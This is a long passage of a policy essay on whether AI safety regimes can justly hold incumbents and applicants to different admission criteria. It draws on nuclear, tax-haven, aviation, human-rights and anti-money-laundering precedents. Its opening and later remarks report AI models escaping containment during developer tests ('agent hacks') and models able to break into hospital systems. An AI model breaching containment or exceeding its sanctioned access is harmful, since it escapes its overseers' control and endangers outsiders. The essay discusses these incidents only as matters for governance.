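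By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web (2026) in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, a developer could fail the containment criterion without breaking the law. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

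Signing the EU's code of practice has not protected OpenAI or Anthropic from scrutiny. Google and Meta have also confirmed incidents, but Bloomberg's report concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies' incidents may have been more serious, or the Commission may know more about them because the companies published more. In the second case, the companies that disclosed the most would be the first to face an investigation.

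## Whether unequal criteria can be justified, and what they cost

All the leading AI developers fail at least one reasonable criterion, so a regime that includes them has to excuse some failures. It can excuse everyone's failures equally, or excuse incumbents and hold applicants to the written standard. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for and against the second option, mostly in debates about war, trade and blame.

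### Differences in risk and capability

The least controversial argument for unequal treatment appeals to danger:

1. An admission criterion serves a purpose, such as preventing catastrophic accidents.
2. Some parties are more dangerous than others, or harder to check.
3. Rules that reflect those differences serve the purpose better than identical rules.
4. A regime may therefore set different rules for different parties.

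This argument is sound, but it mostly supports heavier duties for the leading developers, whose models are the most capable. The European Union and California already impose such duties. The argument supports exempting incumbents only if they are safer than applicants, which they would have to show with the same evidence required of applicants.

The argument also weakens when a regime uses a proxy for danger, such as the location of a company's headquarters. One defence of the American exemption from chip licences is that American courts can reach a US parent company more easily than a foreign one. But every government can police its own companies most easily, so China or Malaysia could use the same defence to exempt its own companies from its rules. An excluded company therefore has little reason to accept this defence. A good safety record is a better ground for lighter treatment because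 a company from any country can have one.

### Keeping powerful parties inside

Another argument for unequal criteria is that a regime without the leading states would cover only a small part of the danger. If those states will join only on easier terms, offering those terms may reduce more risk than insisting on equal ones. Nye's defence of nuclear inequality has this form.

A simple model helps to show when the argument works. Let p be the powerful party's share of the total risk. Suppose that the regime removes a fraction r of every other member's risk, and would remove a fraction q of the powerful party's risk on easier terms. Suppose also that the other members resent the exemption and comply less, so that the regime removes only a fraction r′ of their risk. Admitting the powerful party on easier terms, instead of leaving it outside, reduces the total risk only if:

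p × q > (1 − p) × (r − r′)

In a hypothetical case, p is 0.4, q is 0.3 and r is 0.5, so the left side is 0.12. If resentment lowers the other members' risk reduction from 0.5 to 0.4, the right side is 0.06 and the exemption is worthwhile. If resentment lowers it to 0.25, the right side is 0.15 and the exemption does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real values for AI, but resentment can affect compliance. Brazil, for example, ruled out new nuclear inspection duties until the nuclear states had made progress on disarmament.

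The argument also assumes that the powerful party would stay out without an exemption. This is hard to verify because any party that wants an exemption has a reason to threaten to stay out. An exemption also may not secure membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let France and China keep their nuclear weapons, but neither joined until 1992.

Even when the threat is genuine, founders should look for the concession that reduces safety the least. A guaranteed seat on the governing board gives a powerful state more influence than other states but leaves its developers subject to inspection. An exemption from inspection removes the protection the regime was supposed to provide.

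### Brown's defence of inconsistency

The argument that a selectively applied norm is better than none comes largely from the debate on humanitarian intervention, the use of force to stop atrocities in another country. Governments intervene in some cases and ignore others that look just as bad. Chris Brown (2003), in *Selective humanitarianism*, a British scholar of international relations, defended this inconsistency. He restated his view in Duck of Minerva's *Theses on Consistency and Intervention* (2011), ten days after Western air strikes on Libya began. His argument runs roughly as follows:

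1. States that are able to stop atrocities can't act everywhere.
2. If they had to be consistent, they could therefore never act.
3. Bystanders who could have prevented an atrocity share responsibility for it.
4. It is therefore better to act in some cases than in none.

Brown says consistency is a virtue, but "it isn't the only virtue". He accepts that Western governments acted in Libya rather than Côte d'Ivoire partly because Libya had more oil and was closer to Europe. He considers these reasons legitimate because no state will risk its soldiers for purely altruistic reasons.

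The American lawyer Lea Brilmayer points out in *What's the Matter with Selective Intervention?* that police forces can't enforce every law, but nobody concludes that officers may enforce the law only when they feel like it. Crossley (2020), in *Consistency, Protection, Responsibility*, adds that states with limited resources should use them where the need is greatest. An AI inspectorate with enough staff to examine only five of twenty developers could avoid favouring incumbents by choosing the five with the most capable models or by drawing lots.

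Crossley also answers three other defences of inconsistency: that a general rule allowing intervention would weaken the ban on aggression, that fixed rules prevent officials from using their judgement, and that predictable intervention encourages rebels to provoke atrocities. Crossley's main response is that states now have many tools besides force, including diplomacy, sanctions and aid, so they can respond to every serious case without doing the same thing each time.

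Two of these defences have close equivalents in AI governance. Officials may want waivers so they can judge unusual cases, and predictable thresholds may encourage developers to train models that score just below them. Crossley concedes that rules can oversimplify, but points out that officials may be biased or badly informed, and that rules make it possible to hold them to account. A regime could also keep its test questions secret to prevent gaming, but still publish its pass mark.

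Brown's argument depends on scarcity, so it is weaker for admission than for intervention. A state that intervenes in Libya may not have enough aircraft left for Côte d'Ivoire. But a committee that has found an incumbent unsafe has already done most of the work needed to remove it, so it would be keeping the incumbent by choice rather than for lack of resources.

Still, Brown is right that dropping an uneven criterion may be worse than keeping it. Suppose a criterion keeps out three dangerous applicants but the regime tolerates two dangerous incumbents. Abolishing the criterion would treat applicants and incumbents alike, but it would leave five dangerous developers in the regime instead of two. The members have good reason to keep the criterion while they deal with the incumbents, but Brown's argument does not justify leaving the incumbents alone.

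### Like cases and legitimate rules

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, by contrast, would rather apply strict liability to the makers of both washing machines and cars, or to neither, than to only one of them. Strict liability makes manufacturers pay for accidents even when they were not careless. He kept this preference even on the assumption that strict liability was wrong in principle, and he called such uneven solutions "checkerboard" laws. The international lawyer Thomas Franck drew on this example in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995).

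The moral argument for this view is that parties alike in every relevant respect have equal claims on a regime. An incumbent and an applicant that fail a safety criterion by the same margin are alike in the respect that matters, so the regime should admit both or exclude both.

Equal treatment could mean admitting both developers or excluding both, and the argument doesn't settle which. Poland made the League of Nations' minority system more equal in 1934 by escaping from it, which helped none of the people the system protected. Dworkin's ranking of equal treatment above preventing accidents is plausible for washing machines, where an uneven rule is unfair and the extra accidents are limited. It is much less plausible if admitting one more careless developer could help someone make a pathogen. Excluding both developers would be fair and safe, but only if the incumbent then stopped building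 dangerous models, which exclusion may not achieve. Equal treatment therefore matters in AI safety, but it can't always take priority.

Franck also gives a practical reason for consistency:

1. International law has few means of compulsion, so it depends heavily on voluntary compliance.
2. States comply more readily with rules that they regard as legitimate.
3. A rule loses legitimacy when officials treat like cases differently without a principled reason.
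4. Uneven application therefore reduces compliance.

Franck names four indicators of a rule's legitimacy. A rule has determinacy if it is clear, and symbolic validation if ceremonies, titles and similar cues mark it as authoritative. It has coherence if officials apply it the same way in similar cases and it fits with the principles of other rules. It has adherence if lawmakers made it by an accepted procedure.

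The least coherent rule on his account is a bill of attainder, a law directed at named people, which the US Constitution forbids. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 was just as specific, though it was an emergency control rather than a punishment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India has the same fault, except that it benefits the one country it names.

Coherence doesn't require identical treatment. Franck's example is GATT, the 1947 trade agreement that required each member to extend any trade advantage to all the others. Members later allowed lower tariffs on goods from poorer countries, because strict equality would have worked against the agreement's aim of expanding trade for everyone. Franck accepts this exception because it follows a general principle and serves the agreement's purpose, unlike an imaginary plan to cancel the debts of countries whose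 names begin with the letters A to M.

Clear wording also makes excuses harder. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, partly over the mining of its harbours. The United States had reserved the right to keep any dispute it considered "domestic" away from the court, and could have ended the case that way. Its lawyers didn't try, and Franck suggests that no lawyer would have wanted to call an attack on foreign harbours a domestic matter. A vaguer test, such as whether a company shows a "strong commitment" to safety, would give an official much more room to favour a friend.

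The same case shows the limits of Franck's argument. The United States lost, and in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Clear rules may have influenced what American lawyers were willing to argue without changing what their government did. Besides cases like this, Franck cites research on why people in American communities obey the law. Neither kind of evidence measures how much compliance a regime loses when it applies a rule unevenly.

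### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

Incumbents accused of hypocrisy often reply that the accusation is irrelevant. A hypocritical criticism can be true, because its truth depends on the facts about the party criticised, and the critic's own conduct usually isn't one of those facts. Logicians call the mistake of thinking otherwise *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too".

If careful, well-funded incumbents have all tried to meet an admission standard and failed, their failures are some evidence that the standard is impractical, but not that the danger it addresses is imaginary. The sensible response may be to change the standard for everyone.

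Many philosophers think that hypocrites lose the standing to blame, meaning the right to hold another person to account, even when their criticism is true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen opened *Casting the First Stone* (2006) by describing an interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain said that no grievance could justify "the deliberate targeting of innocent civilians" by Palestinians. Cohen didn't dispute the principle but questioned whether the ambassador was in a position to voice this condemnation. He argued that a critic can lose that position by having done something similar or by sharing responsibility for the wrong.

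A later reply, also titled *Casting the first stone*, applies the test to Cohen, arguing that anger motivated his condemnation of Israel and that he had no standing to voice it. The exchange illustrates a practical weakness of arguments about standing, since each side can question the other's right to speak without ever addressing the original issue.

Shared responsibility may be the more useful idea for AI regimes. If existing members shut a country out of their joint model evaluations and then mark it down for not taking part, they helped cause the failure. This objection applies even if the members' own evaluations are excellent.

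Two American philosophers, Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018), try to explain why hypocrites lose their standing. In their main example, Jeff and Kate both cheat on a law school entrance test, and Jeff then reproaches Kate for cheating. Having cheated doesn't by itself make Jeff a hypocrite, because he might blame himself just as much. He is a hypocrite if he is disposed to blame others for cheating but not himself, and has no good reason for the difference. In slightly shortened form, their argument is:

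1. A hypocrite's disposition to blame others but not himself rejects the impartiality of morality.
2. Rejecting impartiality means rejecting the equality of persons.
3. The equality of persons is what gives each person the right to blame others.
4. Anyone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits that right.
5. The hypocrite therefore forfeits the right to blame others for breaking the same norm.

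In a related argument from 2010, R. Jay Wallace held that hypocrites protect themselves from criticism while exposing others to it, and so treat other people's interests as less important than their own. Fritz and Miller agree that equality is the central issue, but object that his account works only when the blame affects the other person. Wallace himself thought hypocritical blame was wrong even when kept private.

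The philosopher Macalester Bell denies that hypocrites lose the right to blame others. She points out that nobody thinks people lose this right by blaming in a petty or arrogant way. Fritz and Miller answer that hypocrisy is different because hypocrites reject the equality on which the right depends.

The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raises a harder problem for their answer. People who blame themselves severely for small wrongs but excuse other people's serious ones also reject moral equality, yet it seems odd to say that they have lost the right to blame anyone. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the equality argument against this kind of criticism, so the dispute is still open.

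Even if Fritz and Miller are right, their conclusion applies only norm by norm, so a government that is hypocritical about testing its models may still have standing to complain about chip smuggling. They also say that a lack of standing doesn't settle whether blame is appropriate overall, since other considerations may count in its favour. A critic that blames itself equally isn't a hypocrite, so a company that had disclosed its own containment failure and accepted a penalty for it could reasonably object to a similar failure elsewhere.

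It is also uncertain how far the argument applies to states and companies. Governments change, and a new minister may sincerely condemn what a predecessor did. International law's principle of sovereign equality might replace the equality of persons, but it exists to protect states from one another, which doesn't imply that they have equal moral standing.

### Three questions in one complaint

Arguments about double standards often combine three questions that can have different answers:

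- Is the criterion sound?
- May this party enforce it?
- Must the excluded party comply?

Suppose a regime's members have all had containment failures, and they refuse an applicant because of a similar one. If such failures predict serious harm, the criterion is sound no matter who wrote it. The members' own record affects whether they should enforce it. They may have legal authority under the founding agreement but little moral standing, much as a police officer who speeds can still issue a valid ticket. If their record makes the decision hard to trust, they could let someone independent make it without changing the criterion.

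Whether the applicant must comply depends partly on what it is asked to do. If its models could break into hospitals' computer systems, it should contain them whatever the members do, because it owes that duty to the people it might harm. Its duty to accept the members' penalties is weaker, particularly if it never joined the agreement. India, for example, has no obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it never signed it. Franck thinks states have some duties simply as members of the international community, such as keeping their treaties, but following a new AI body's admission rules would hardly be one of them.

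In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal treated whether Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the law of submarine warfare and whether to punish him for it as separate questions. It found that he had broken the law, but his lawyer had shown that the US Navy fought in a similar way in the Pacific. The judges still treated the law as valid, but they didn't count his breaches of it when they set his sentence. They gave him ten years for other crimes.

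An excluded party that proves a double standard has a good claim to equal treatment, and perhaps to a different judge, but it hasn't shown that its models are safe.

### Hypocrisy and American power

Double standards may also do political harm to the states that apply them. Martha Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, considers why a single dominant power often fails to get its way, and describes three social limits on its power. It needs other states to accept its power as legitimate, which gives them some influence over it. It builds institutions to secure that acceptance, but then has difficulty controlling their rules. Its interests also conflict with the principles it has proclaimed, which tempts it into hypocrisy.

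Finnemore doesn't think hypocrisy is always damaging. If it goes unchecked, other states stop seeing the dominant power as legitimate. But a limited amount lets a government keep promoting an ideal that it sometimes can't realistically follow, and the ideal may still influence events for decades. A rule requiring perfect consistency might lead governments to promise less.

Finnemore later developed the argument with the political scientist Henry Farrell. In an essay excerpted in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013), they call hypocrisy central to American "soft power", the ability to get other countries to accept American actions as legitimate. They argue that American hypocrisy matters more than other countries' because most of the world lives within an order the United States built.

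This argument is historical and includes no estimate of how much a given act of hypocrisy reduces cooperation. Crooked Timber also mentions the realist view that countries cooperate with Washington because of its material power and that its hypocrisy is irrelevant. The early response to the November 2026 chip rule fits that view fairly well. Singapore opened talks and Thailand promised closer checks, although the rule favoured American companies in both countries.

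The damage that Finnemore describes could take longer to appear. A government that resents a rule might enforce it half-heartedly, refuse the next request or put more effort into a rival organisation. Finnemore was writing when the United States had no close rival, but states unhappy with American AI rules can now join a Chinese-led body. That probably makes hypocrisy more damaging, but there is no good evidence on how many of the body's signatories joined because they were unhappy with those rules.

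### Experiments on whataboutism

The evidence is better on how the public reacts to charges of hypocrisy. Whataboutism means answering criticism by pointing to someone else's similar misconduct, usually the critic's. In May 2021, for example, Western governments condemned Belarus for forcing down an airliner to arrest a dissident. Russia replied that the Bolivian president's plane had had to land in Vienna in 2013, when the United States was looking for the intelligence leaker Edward Snowden.

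Chow and Levin (2024), who summarise their study in *6+1 Questions*, tested the tactic in an online survey of 2,452 American adults in August and September 2021. Each participant read two invented reports set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a government mistreated refugees in detention centres and planned to deport them. The offending country was randomly chosen from Russia, Turkey and Germany. In every version, the United States criticised that country and promised or threatened punishment.

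Each participant then read that the country had declined to comment, denied wrongdoing, or accused the United States of a double standard. The accusation cited a recent, similar American misdeed, an older, similar one, or an unrelated one (the torture of terrorism suspects). Chow and Levin measured the shares of participants who approved of the American criticism and who supported sanctions. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with participants who read that the country had declined to comment.

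| American misdeed mentioned | Approval of US criticism | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | −18 | −10 |
| Older and similar | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated | −7 | No significant change |

These are large effects for a few sentences. They were nearly the same whether the accusation came from Russia or Germany, although Chow and Levin had expected Americans to pay more attention to an ally. In the refugee story, the effects were smaller when the accusation came from Turkey, possibly because participants already knew that it had taken in many Syrians. An incumbent therefore can't assume that the public will ignore a charge of hypocrisy just because it comes from a rival.

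Chow and Levin also examined why approval fell. About 32% of the effect came from participants doubting that the criticism reflected a genuine American commitment. About 12% came from doubts that the United States was the right country to police such conduct, and only 5% from a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent. These percentages depend on statistical assumptions that the experiment couldn't test, because Chow and Levin didn't assign participants' doubts at random.

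In January 2022 they ran a second experiment with 3,200 American adults, in which the US government answered the accusation. In the refugee story, saying the United States had investigated the complaints and taken action reduced the damage to approval by 11 points, and pointing to its wider record of helping refugees reduced it by 8. Dismissing the accusation as a distraction didn't help. This fits Fritz and Miller's view that people who also blame themselves keep their standing. But in the election story, none of the American replies made a significant difference.

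### Weak effects and the limits of surveys

Some findings suggest that whataboutism is less powerful than the main results imply. In the first experiment, unrelated accusations had no clear effect on support for sanctions. A country excluded from an AI regime for poor security would therefore probably gain little support by bringing up an unrelated American war.

Two earlier sets of experiments compared whataboutism with other replies to an argument. Participants generally found it more reasonable than other personal attacks, such as calling the speaker stupid, but less reasonable than a logical counterargument. The differences were significant for political and personal topics but not for scientific ones. If people regard model testing as a scientific topic, the results from election interference may not carry over. These studies are weak evidence that the tactic fails, because they were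 small, with 140 participants in one and groups of secondary school students in the other, and neither compared whataboutism with giving no reply.

Chow and Levin's design may also have exaggerated the effect. They told respondents that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation against the United States. In real disputes, the public often hears an accusation and a denial together, and may not know which to believe. The survey also recorded opinions immediately, so it can't show whether they lasted.

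The experiments are even weaker evidence about governments. The participants were American citizens judging their own government's criticism of another country. They had no trade or alliances to protect and no intelligence reports. A ten-point fall in support for sanctions might worry a president before an election, but it doesn't show that the president would lift them. The experiments also didn't test whether the accused country becomes less willing to follow a rule when its critic breaks the same one, which is the effect that matters most for an AI regime.

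Officials behave as though whataboutism matters. In 1985 the Reagan administration paid for a conference in Washington to rebut Soviet comparisons between the American invasion of Grenada and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 2014 President Obama gave a speech in Brussels rejecting Russia's comparisons between its takeover of Crimea and Western action in Kosovo and Iraq. But Obama kept sanctions on Russia. Governments may spend time and money answering a charge of hypocrisy without changing their policy.

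### A test for a justified difference

These arguments allow some unequal treatment, but they also suggest four conditions that it should meet:

- The regime states the difference and the reason for it openly.
- The difference serves the regime's own purpose.
- Any party that meets the stated condition can receive the same treatment.
- The regime reviews the difference by a set date.

The requirement that any qualifying party be eligible has a precedent in trade law. The European Union once gave extra tariff cuts to twelve developing countries that were fighting drug production and trafficking, including Pakistan. India challenged the scheme at the World Trade Organization. In 2004 the organisation's appeal judges accepted that rich countries could treat developing countries differently according to their needs, but ruled against the scheme because the list was closed and had no criteria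 for adding other countries with the same problem.

Several of the differences discussed so far fail at least one condition:

| Difference in treatment | Stated openly | Serves the purpose | Open to any party that qualifies | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five states may keep nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | No, the list closed in 1967 | Not since 1995 for the treaty's duration |
| Nuclear trade waiver for India | Yes | Partly | No | No |
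| Extra time for older models under the EU AI Act | Yes | Partly | Yes, for models on the market before August 2025 | Ends in August 2027 |
| Lighter duties for low-revenue developers in California | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |
| Chip licence exemption for US-headquartered companies | Yes | Partly | No, for companies based elsewhere | Public comments only |
| Exemption of American open-weight models from US review | No | Weakly | No, for foreign companies | None published |

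How far a purpose justifies unequal criteria varies from case to case. Giving companies time to adapt to a new law is an ordinary administrative need, even though an old model can be as dangerous as a new one. In the nuclear case, the purpose supports a closed list of nuclear-weapon states but not letting those states keep their weapons permanently. A regime would have to argue about the purpose in each case, and the other conditions only make that argument easier.

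Incumbents can also satisfy the test on paper with a rule like the hypothetical one requiring three years of published safety policy. The regime should therefore check whether an equally safe applicant could qualify within a reasonable time.

A review date does little if members can remove it. GATT's members first allowed tariff preferences for poorer countries in 1971 through a ten-year waiver, then replaced it in 1979 with a permanent decision. That may have been good policy, since many of the countries were still poor. But the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise extended it indefinitely in 1995, and in doing so gave up their strongest means of pressing for disarmament. An AI regime could make an exemption end automatically unless members, including those without the exemption, vote to renew it.

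## Reciprocal conditions and equal audits

An applicant that faces a double standard can ask for its own exemption or try to make incumbents meet the criteria they wrote. Small tax havens tried the second approach in the early 2000s by setting reciprocal conditions, promising to comply only if the incumbents did too. In aviation, human rights and finance, governments have instead set up audits that cover every state, including the founders.

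### The OECD's campaign against tax havens

In 1996 the G7 governments asked the OECD to act against tax competition that they considered harmful. The OECD's 1998 report targeted tax havens and "preferential regimes". Tax havens charged little or no tax on the financial income of foreigners. Preferential regimes were special low-tax schemes for the same kinds of mobile business, in countries that otherwise had ordinary taxes. The OECD looked for similar features in both: low tax, secrecy about how the rules worked, and a failure to share information with foreign tax authorities.

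The OECD justified the campaign partly by the need for a "level playing field". But Luxembourg and Switzerland abstained from the vote on the recommendation (OECD 1998, note), and under the OECD's founding convention, a recommendation does not apply to a member that abstains. Outsiders had most reason to ask about these two members. The political scientist J. C. Sharman points out in *Havens in a Storm* (2006) that both often appear on lists of tax havens, and Eden and Kudrle call Switzerland the "classic practitioner" of banking secrecy for tax evasion.

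The OECD examined its members more gently than it examined non-members. According to the OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000), members first reviewed their own tax schemes and then one another's. They identified 47 as "potentially harmful", including Belgium's co-ordination centres and Ireland's International Financial Services Centre, but had not yet decided whether any did harm. Members had until April 2003 to remove the harmful features, and companies already using the schemes could keep the benefits until the end of 2005.

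An OECD forum drew up a list of possible tax havens from published sources, asked the jurisdictions for information and judged them itself. In June 2000 the OECD named 35 jurisdictions as tax havens and left out six others because they had promised reforms in advance. It also planned a further list of "uncooperative" havens, against which its members could coordinate "defensive measures".

The OECD's reason for treating the two groups differently was that a country that relies on income tax loses revenue when tax competition spreads, so it has some incentive to cooperate, whereas a haven with no income tax does not. That is a fair argument for watching havens more closely, but it doesn't explain why Switzerland, which had declined to cooperate, should be left off a list of uncooperative jurisdictions. The legal scholar Allison Christians raises a more basic objection in *Sovereignty, Taxation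 and Social Contract* (2009), asking why standards written by a "relatively small and elite group" should limit how other nations tax.

### Promises that depended on Switzerland

In December 2000 the Isle of Man promised to meet the OECD's standards if the OECD's members and the island's other main competitors did the same. Other jurisdictions copied the idea. International Tax Review's *Tax havens demand action from OECD members* reported that some havens had made their commitments conditional on the rich countries tackling "their own onshore tax havens".

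Suppose secrecy brings a small jurisdiction $100 million of business a year. If it gives up secrecy alone, $60 million of that moves to Switzerland. If every financial centre gives it up, clients have nowhere secret to go, and the jurisdiction loses only $20 million. The condition therefore saves it $40 million. It also serves the OECD's purpose, because money that moves from one secret account to another is still untaxed.

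In 2001 the OECD narrowed its tests for tax havens to transparency and the exchange of information. It also agreed not to take defensive measures against uncooperative havens any earlier than against members that kept harmful tax schemes. Owen (2004), in *Offshore Survey*, attributes the narrower tests to criticism from outside the OECD and a shift in American policy under President George W. Bush. By April 2002 only seven jurisdictions still refused to cooperate.

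By 2004, according to Owen, members had abolished or were abolishing 18 of their own 47 schemes and had amended 14. After further examination, they decided that another 13, more than a quarter of the total, were harmless. Members were judging one another, although the original list had deliberately included doubtful cases. The two unresolved schemes belonged to Switzerland and Luxembourg.

Both countries kept their banking secrecy until March 2009, when they accepted the OECD's standard on exchanging information. The following month the OECD put them, along with Austria and Belgium, on a public list of places that had accepted the standard but not yet implemented it. Incumbents thus appeared on such a list nine years after the havens did. The reciprocal conditions probably contributed less to this than the financial crisis did. Governments needed revenue, the G20 was threatening sanctions,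 and the Swiss bank UBS had just paid $780 million to settle American charges that it had helped customers evade tax.

The United States has been less willing to accept reciprocal conditions. Under a 2010 law known as FATCA, foreign banks must report their American customers' accounts or face a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States. More than a hundred jurisdictions have since adopted an OECD standard for exchanging account information automatically. As of 2025 the United States had not adopted the standard, and it sent its partners less information than it required from them.

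The havens still did better than Romania, whose 1919 offer on minority rules was also conditional on reciprocity. The great powers could reject that offer because Romania needed them to recognise its new territory. In 2001 the OECD wanted information that only the havens could supply, and its most powerful member had lost enthusiasm for sanctions. getAbstract's summary of Sharman's *Havens in a Storm* calls the outcome a victory for the underdogs. A party seems to need some bargaining power to make a reciprocal condition work, though not very much.

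If a promise depends on every competitor complying, any one of them can release all the others by refusing, and two parties that each wait for the other may never act. Treaty drafters usually avoid this by having the treaty take effect after a set number of ratifications. Havens could similarly have promised to comply once centres holding, say, 80% of offshore deposits had done so.

AI developers could use reciprocal conditions where competition is the obstacle. If a developer withholds a dangerous but profitable product, its customers may buy a similar one from a rival, and the danger remains. The developer could reasonably promise to withhold the product if the leading companies do too. But it has little excuse to wait for competitors before containing its models during tests, because a secure test environment protects outsiders whatever those competitors do.

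### Aviation audits that include the United States

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether other governments supervised their airlines properly, and from 1994 it published the results. If a country failed, its airlines could not add flights to the United States. The FAA used the shared safety standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, but American officials made all the assessments, and no foreign inspectors rated the FAA in return.

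Many governments resented this. ICAO at first offered voluntary, confidential assessments, which did little to raise confidence in countries that didn't volunteer. In 1998 its member states agreed to make audits compulsory for all members, and the universal programme began in January 1999. Auditors work from a standard list of several hundred questions. They audited the United States in 2007 and found that it had implemented about 91% of what they checked, well above the world average.

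ICAO also helps countries that do badly in its audits. Trager and colleagues describe how, after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. For a poor country, an audit that leads to training is much easier to accept than a foreign rating that only leads to restrictions.

The FAA kept its own ratings, and ICAO cannot stop any country's flights. In 2015 ICAO published a "significant safety concern" about Thailand, and the FAA downgraded the country later that year. ICAO's audits therefore made inspections equal but left penalties to individual states, which can still be more lenient towards friendly countries.

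They can also act against an incumbent. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and dozens of countries followed. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, waited until 13 March. These governments could act because they had competent regulators and large enough markets. The case also shows a limit of auditing regulators. Audits had rated the FAA's oversight system highly, but the agency had still approved a flawed aircraft, partly because it had delegated much of the work to Boeing.

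It probably helped that the founders expected to pass the audit. Under a universal audit, the United States lost some dignity and a few weeks of officials' time, and got better information about everyone else. Governments whose leading AI developers would fail some of the criteria have more reason to fear an honest audit.

### Peer review of human rights

An audit can cover every state and still treat them unequally if the reviewers choose what to ask. One example is the UN's Universal Periodic Review, created in 2006 along with the Human Rights Council, which replaced a commission notorious for pursuing some governments and ignoring others. Every UN member undergoes review roughly every five years. The state submits a report, and the UN's human rights office adds a compilation of findings by UN bodies and a summary of submissions from campaigners and other outsiders. Any other government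 may then make recommendations during a session of three and a half hours. The state under review can support a recommendation or merely "note" it.

In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022), the political scientists Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun found that governments tend to use these recommendations to press their rivals on sensitive subjects that threaten a regime's power or legitimacy, such as torture and political repression, and to raise safer subjects with their friends. Two states with equally bad records could therefore receive the same number of recommendations on different subjects, such as mainly the secret police for one and mainly schools for the other.

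This makes a double standard hard to see in simple counts. Friendly reviews can still be useful. Terman and Erik Voeten found in an earlier study (2018) that governments are more likely to accept a recommendation from a strategic partner, and a mild request that a government accepts may do more good than a severe one it ignores.

For AI, the finding suggests that governments reviewing each other's developers should not each choose their own questions. American reviewers might ask a British company about its paperwork and a Chinese company about bioweapons. ICAO's standard list of questions largely prevents such differences in aviation audits. AI reviewers could still add questions, as long as they asked the same ones of every developer with similar models.

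Attendance is the other weak point. For years almost every state attended its review. Israel missed its review in January 2013 but took part that October. In November 2025 the United States did not attend its own review, and the council had to postpone it. The council has no penalty for absence beyond embarrassment, which is a weak deterrent for a government that has already announced it won't take part.

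### The United States and the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and, with its regional partners, assesses about 200 jurisdictions by a common method. Assessors grade a country's laws against 40 recommendations and how well its system works in practice on 11 outcomes. The FATF can penalize countries with serious weaknesses by putting them on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes banks warier of dealing with them.

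In December 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest of four grades both for its rules on company ownership and for how well it prevented criminals from hiding behind companies. American states let people set up companies without recording who really owned them. FATF had failed the United States on much the same point in 2006, and it did not list the country either time.

In 2016, FATF followed its published rules and did not waive them for the United States, a powerful founder. One way for a country to come under review for listing was to score "low" or "moderate" on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two "lows". The United States had one "low" and two "moderates", with strong results on terrorist financing and sanctions. It met none of the other thresholds either. Because the rule added up results across the whole system, a country could fail completely on one subject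 without risking a penalty.

Adding up results is reasonable if the weaknesses are independent and a good police force can make up for a poor company register, but less reasonable when one weakness harms other countries. The United States registers millions of companies a year, and criminals abroad can use them, so its failure probably mattered more to other countries than a small economy's low grades in every area.

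FATF has sometimes been strict with its own members. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria unless the country abolished anonymous savings accounts, which it did. FATF put Turkey on the grey list in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. Since 2024 it has also prioritized its members and other rich countries when choosing which countries that failed its evaluations to review for listing. Membership alone therefore doesn't protect a country, but Austria, Turkey and South Africa were not great powers.

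### Global Shell Games

Official assessments mostly rely on laws, statistics and interviews. Sharman and two other political scientists, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson, tested the rule on company ownership directly in a field experiment, published as *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that sell ready-made companies, in some 180 countries. FATF's standards require such firms to establish who the customer is, usually by asking for certified identity documents.

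The researchers varied the emails at random, so differences in the replies were likely to be due to the wording. In the baseline version, the customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and only 8 in rich countries. Firms that specialised in incorporation were laxer in the United States than almost anywhere else. Mentioning the rules did not make firms noticeably more careful.

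The researchers did not complete any purchases, so some firms may have asked for documents later. Asking for a passport copy is also easier than checking whether its holder controls the company. But these limitations applied to havens and rich countries alike, so they are unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

The most likely explanation is outside pressure. Havens had faced blacklists since 2000 and had tightened their rules in response, while rich countries had mostly written the rules for others. A regime that inspected only the places where scandals were expected would have inspected the wrong places.

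An AI regime could copy the method by having testers open ordinary accounts with every developer, send the same dangerous requests and record which models helped. Developers would find it hard to prepare for such a test, and the testers would not need permission from a founding government. But they would need legal protection and a safe way to handle any dangerous answers.

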